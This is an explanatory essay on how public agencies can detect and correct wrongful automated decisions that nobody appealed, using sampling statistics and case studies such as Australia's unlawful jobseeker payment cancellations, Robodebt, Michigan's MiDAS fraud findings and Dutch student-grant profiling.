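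## Finding and correcting wrong decisions that nobody appealed

Appeals help only people who know there is something to contest. When software rejects job applicants without their knowledge, appeals leave most errors uncorrected.

The organisation has to look for wrong decisions that nobody appealed on its own initiative. It can start by reviewing a few hundred past decisions and, if it finds a fault, may end up correcting thousands.

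### Deciding a random sample again

Suppose a benefits office refused 20,000 claims last year that nobody appealed. It picks 400 of them with a random number generator, because a manager choosing by hand might favour tidy files. Someone removes the outcome, the software's score and earlier officers' notes from the files, then mixes in some approved cases so that reviewers can't assume every file is a refusal. Experienced officers who had no part in the original decisions decide each case from the evidence and the law. The office compares their answers with the originals, and another officer settles the disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom.

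Rereading the case file may not be enough to find a wrong decision. An officer who reread one of HMRC's child benefit files might have seen a record of a flight out but none of a flight back, and agreed that the family had left. Reviewers should phone the people in at least some of the sampled cases and ask for information missing from the file.

If the original decision was wrong in 40 of the 400 refusals, the estimated error rate is 10%. The 95% margin of error is:

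**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the share of sampled decisions that were wrong and n is the number of decisions sampled. With p = 0.1 and n = 400, the square root is 0.015 and the margin is 0.029, or about 3 percentage points either way. The true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which means the office wrongly refused between 1,400 and 2,600 of the 20,000 people.

| Refusals reviewed | Margin at a 10% error rate | Staff time at 30 minutes each |
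|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 50 hours |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 200 hours |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 800 hours |

Reviewing four times as many decisions only halves the margin of error, so 400 is a sensible sample size to start with. The margin hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so an organisation that makes a million a year can also learn a lot from reviewing 400.

Even if reviewers find no errors in 400 cases, the error rate could be as high as about 0.75% (3 divided by 400), or 150 of the 20,000 people. Reviewers also make mistakes. If 2% of refusals are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5% of the correct ones, the measured error rate will be about 7%. Having two officers independently decide some of the same cases shows how reliable their answers are.

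The sample identifies only 40 of the roughly 2,000 people wrongly refused. To find the others, the office has to work out what the 40 cases have in common. If 25 of them involve back pay, for example, it can search all 20,000 files for back pay.

Managers may not want to check decisions that nobody appealed, since finding an error rate of 10% would mean owing money to people who have not asked for it. It helps if somebody outside the unit draws the sample to be checked, and if the organisation decides beforehand what error rate will make it pause the software.

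### Planted cases and checks by group

An organisation can also send invented cases through its live process, from the application form to the final letter, and check whether the decisions are correct. Pairs of cases that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name, are particularly useful. If only one is rejected, that detail is the likely reason, though the organisation should repeat the test in case different reviewers handled the two cases.

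Checking error rates by group can reveal differences that do not show in the overall rate. Suppose 40 of the 400 sampled refusals concern disabled people, and 10 of those are wrong (25%), compared with 30 of the other 360 (8%). The overall error rate is still 10%. With only 40 cases, the margin of error on the 25% is about 13 points, so the office should draw a larger sample of disabled applicants before relying on that figure. Comparing refusal rates takes less work than comparing error rates, but as with the Home Office's marriage checks, a gap in outcomes does not show which decisions were wrong.

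| Check | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common errors, including ones nobody expected | Rare errors, and facts missing from the file |
| Planted cases | Known weak points, and different treatment of near-identical people | Faults that nobody thought of testing, and problems with messy real data |
| Error rates by group | Errors concentrated in one group | Errors spread evenly, and groups the organisation does not record |

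All three methods depend on somebody knowing the right decision. In Australia, two government agencies checked their cancellations of jobseekers' payments against rules that no longer matched the law.

### Jobseeker payments that software went on cancelling

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia, which pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Someone who collects five demerits can enter the "Penalty Zone". In this zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, the person's payments are cancelled, and they go at least four weeks without payments and have to reapply.

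Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to cancel the payment at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

The agencies did not change the software. An official still considered whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse, but if the official recorded that there was none, the software immediately cancelled the payment without anyone considering the new question. Someone reading these files would have seen that an official was involved in every case and could easily have assumed that the official had decided to cancel.

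The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellations were unlawful and affected 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, apparently because the footnote mark 2 directly follows 964 in the Ombudsman's text. Information Age's report gives 1,009 because it includes another 45 people whose payments the software cancelled under a related power after DEWR had ordered the pause. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) confirms the 964 and counts 985 decisions, since some people lost their payment more than once.

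These jobseekers knew their money had stopped, but they had little reason to suspect that an official should have made a further decision. Someone who had missed an appointment without an excuse would probably have seen nothing to appeal. The second report also found that Services Australia's letters did not explain its penalty decisions well enough.

### Why the quality checks found nothing

DEWR believed the 2022 amendment merely brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said they had never designed that wording to support automated decisions. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". DEWR replied that it expected no change to processes, and the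 Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising further concerns.

After the law changed, DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's own business rules. Services Australia's quality checks covered whether decisions had a basis in law, but the agency assumed that the automated cancellations did. Officers re-deciding a random sample of cases using the same internal guidance would also have missed the legal fault.

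An auditor who started from the amended law could have found the error in a handful of files by looking for the official's reasons for choosing to cancel. A planted case could also have exposed it, if the test writer had used the example of the person who arrives late on the same day.

Breaking down the decisions by group would at least have given the agencies a reason to review the files. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only 16% of people using the main employment service over roughly the same period. That gap is large enough to investigate, though it does not prove discrimination on its own, because the 16% covers everyone in the service, not just those in the Penalty Zone.

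Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning. If cancellations came at a steady rate, about a third of them happened in those ten months.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations as soon as the lawyers raised the problem, but thought it should have acted soon after the March draft. Pausing would have cost the government only around A$50,000 a month, even if every cancellation had been justified, because there were about 36 cancellations a month and each meant roughly A$1,440 in lost payments.

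### Repaying the 964

DEWR first wrote to the people affected in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. Limits on back payments left no practical remedy under social security law, so DEWR used a general government scheme that compensates people for official mistakes. It reviewed each case and recommended compensation if it thought an official using the new discretion would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 people (68%), and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each.

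Those 651 people did not have to claim the basic amount, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process neither fair nor reasonable. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a second claim, and anyone DEWR turned down had to find evidence from up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it, and its final letter did not state how much the person would get.

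DEWR has designed a different process for two other groups of cancellations, some dating back to December 2020. It is inviting people to apply in batches, which began in October 2026. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement will usually be enough to claim the missed payments and up to A$250 of other losses. Larger claims need evidence, and the department aims to decide within 90 days.

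The new process lets people claim all their losses at once, which addresses one of the Ombudsman's criticisms. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* also promises clear letters and funding for a network of legal centres to help claimants. But people now have to apply even for the basic amount. The invitations go out by email, sometimes more than five years after the cancellation, and anyone who misses the message or distrusts the department may get nothing.

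DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that some people lost no money because they had found a job or moved to another benefit, which is a reason not to pay everyone. The government already holds some of the records needed to check this, so it could pay the clear cases automatically and invite claims only from the others.

### The partial restart of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two of the paused penalties. It can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and cancel payments to people whose payments were suspended and who do not get back in touch within four weeks. The power used for the 964 unlawful cancellations is still paused. Duggan, the department's Secretary, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the remaining penalties would stay paused until the necessary safeguards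 were in place, including human involvement in key decisions. He expected them to resume in early 2027. The government has set aside A$44 million to repair the system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

In the four-week cancellations, a separate fault made the software start counting from the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice telling the person to reconnect, so people lost about two days. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports the department's assurance that it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Software can reliably count 28 days from the right date, and Duggan points out that the department has to administer the law that Parliament passed.

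Five welfare and legal organisations on DEWR's advisory group opposed the restart of payment cancellations. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they argue that the department has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions. They say that people routinely wait more than three hours on the department's helpline, and that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, The Antipoverty Centre also objects that the department can cancel a payment without human oversight.

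In 2022, Parliament required DEWR to adopt the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated decisions. The framework was still a draft when the cancellations resumed.

One of the five organisations, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 counts people who lost their payments under a different power, so the two figures do not conflict. Many of the 310,000 might have lost their payments two days later anyway, so the number who would otherwise have kept them is probably much smaller. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that number, which DEWR would need to know how much harm the fault did.

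The objection about human oversight seems the most serious. Correct counting does not help someone who failed to reply because they were in hospital or had lost their phone. DEWR could choose 400 cancellations at random from the first months, ring each person affected and publish how many had a good reason for not responding. If cancellations return to their earlier level, 400 would be less than two days' worth.

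### Robodebt

The same two agencies had good reason to be careful because of Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme. Its software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Averaging annual income over 26 fortnights produces false debts for people with irregular work. Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then spends six months on benefits has earned A$26,000 that year. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, which looks like undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

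Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before Robodebt began, that calculating debts by averaging income might not be lawful. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told senior managers that the scheme was raising false debts, and a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against Carney's ruling or apply it to other people. The letters asked recipients to check their income but did not properly explain the averaging, so many could not tell why they supposedly owed money. The royal commission, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

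The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and stopped relying on averaging alone. It announced refunds in May 2020. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, he recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

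### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. When an employer's records and a claimant's did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

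Claimants' lawyers recognised the pattern from their cases and sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped using software alone to make fraud findings that August and completed a review of earlier findings two years later.

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
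| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from the first 22,427 fully automated findings that the agency reviewed. Staff involvement seems to have helped, with an error rate of 44%, but the two rates are not fairly comparable because staff and software probably handled different kinds of case. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud. The agency repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement with people it had falsely accused.

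### Dutch student grants

The Dutch student finance agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012, its staff used a risk profile to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. Students scored higher if they were younger, attended vocational college or lived close to their parents. Inspectors then visited the chosen students' homes. Students whom DUO penalised knew about the accusation, but not why DUO had picked them.

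DUO did not record students' migration background, so it could not easily see which groups its profile singled out. Lawyers noticed that nearly all their clients in these cases had a migration background, and Dutch journalists reported this in June 2023. The government suspended the use of the profile. The accountancy firm PwC then found that the process had indirectly discriminated, and researchers were able to measure the difference using figures on migration background from Statistics Netherlands.

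In November 2024 the education minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that the government would refund the fines and reclaimed grants of more than 10,000 students, at a cost of €61 million, or about €6,000 each. Students did not have to prove that they had lived away from home. Some had probably broken the rules, but the government had gathered the evidence against them through a discriminatory process.

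### A procedure for correcting many decisions

Routine quality checks did not start the correction in any of these four cases.

| Case | First known warning | Practice stopped | Wider correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 | Refunds announced in May 2020 |
| Michigan | Claimants' lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | Review finished in August 2017 |
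| Dutch student grants | Journalists, June 2023 | June 2023 | Refunds announced in November 2024 |
| Australian jobseekers | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | July 2024 | First letters in June 2025 |

An organisation that finds such a fault should first stop the software from making more of the affected decisions. It can do this before it is certain, because it can restart the software if the warning turns out to be wrong. It also has to stop any action that follows from past decisions, such as debt collection and automatic letters. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning jobseekers that their next failure could lead to cancellation, seven months after DEWR paused those cancellations.

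The next step is to use the decision records, not a list of complainants, to identify everyone affected. The search should cover related powers and other versions of the software, since DEWR's first pause did not cover the rule that cut off another 45 people. Counting people and decisions separately avoids some of the confusion over the 964.

Then the organisation either cancels the decisions in bulk or remakes each one. People should not have to wait for a final answer to get relief. The organisation can suspend every debt on the first day and restore every payment still stopped.

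An agency should repay whatever it can calculate without requiring people to claim, because few people get anything if they have to ask, as happened with HMRC's compensation for child benefit families. A benefits agency usually has people's bank details on file. If it can't reach someone, it can hold the money, try other addresses and advertise through charities.

A letter should tell each person which decision was wrong, when the organisation made it, what part software played, how much the organisation is repaying and how to claim more. People who believed the original decision may have blamed themselves for years, so the letter should say that the mistake was the organisation's. The organisation should also write to people whose cases it reviewed and left unchanged, because they may want to challenge that result.

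Finally, the organisation has to fix the cause and test the repair against the law, not just against its own specification. DEWR's repairs to two earlier software errors created a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. A new random sample of decisions, taken a month or two after the restart, would show whether the repair worked.

### When to reverse everything at once

Bulk reversal is fast, but it also benefits people whose original decision was right. Where only money is at stake, it costs less than individual review if:

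**(1 − q) × V < C**

In this formula, q is the share of the decisions that were wrong, V is the average sum at stake and C is the cost of reviewing one case, including the harm from the extra delay. For the 964 jobseekers, q was 0.68 according to DEWR's own review, and V was about A$1,440. Paying everyone would have cost about A$460 extra per person, or about A$450,000 in total. Individual review was worthwhile only if it cost less than that, which seems very unlikely once the count includes the letters, the second reviews and the months that people waited for money they needed for food and rent.

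The calculation matters less if the organisation had no legal power to make the decisions. A debt based only on averaged income is invalid even if better evidence might show that the person owes something, so the Australian government could cancel all such debts together. The Ombudsman similarly found that the decisions against the jobseekers were unlawful, even though lawful decisions might also have gone against some of them.

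The main objection to bulk reversal is that it rewards people who broke the rules, at the expense of taxpayers and those who followed them. This is a fair criticism of the Dutch refunds, but the alternative was to re-examine where thousands of students had lived up to 12 years earlier. Few could still have proved where they lived, and the burden would have fallen on the group that DUO had discriminated against.

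In other cases, reversing decisions in bulk could do serious harm. A platform that restored every account it had banned for sharing child abuse material would let real offenders back in, so it would have to review those bans one by one. Wrong approvals also need individual review, because a landlord or a patient may have relied on the approval, and cancelling it without a hearing could create a new injustice.

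Michigan could have combined the two approaches. It could have cancelled all 40,195 fully automated fraud findings as soon as it knew that most were wrong, and reviewed only the 22,589 that involved staff. About 6,000 people with correct findings against them would have benefited, but about 34,000 falsely accused people would not have had to wait for the review, which took until August 2017. The agency did not know the error rates in 2015, but re-deciding 400 cases of each kind would have given it a good estimate of both within weeks.
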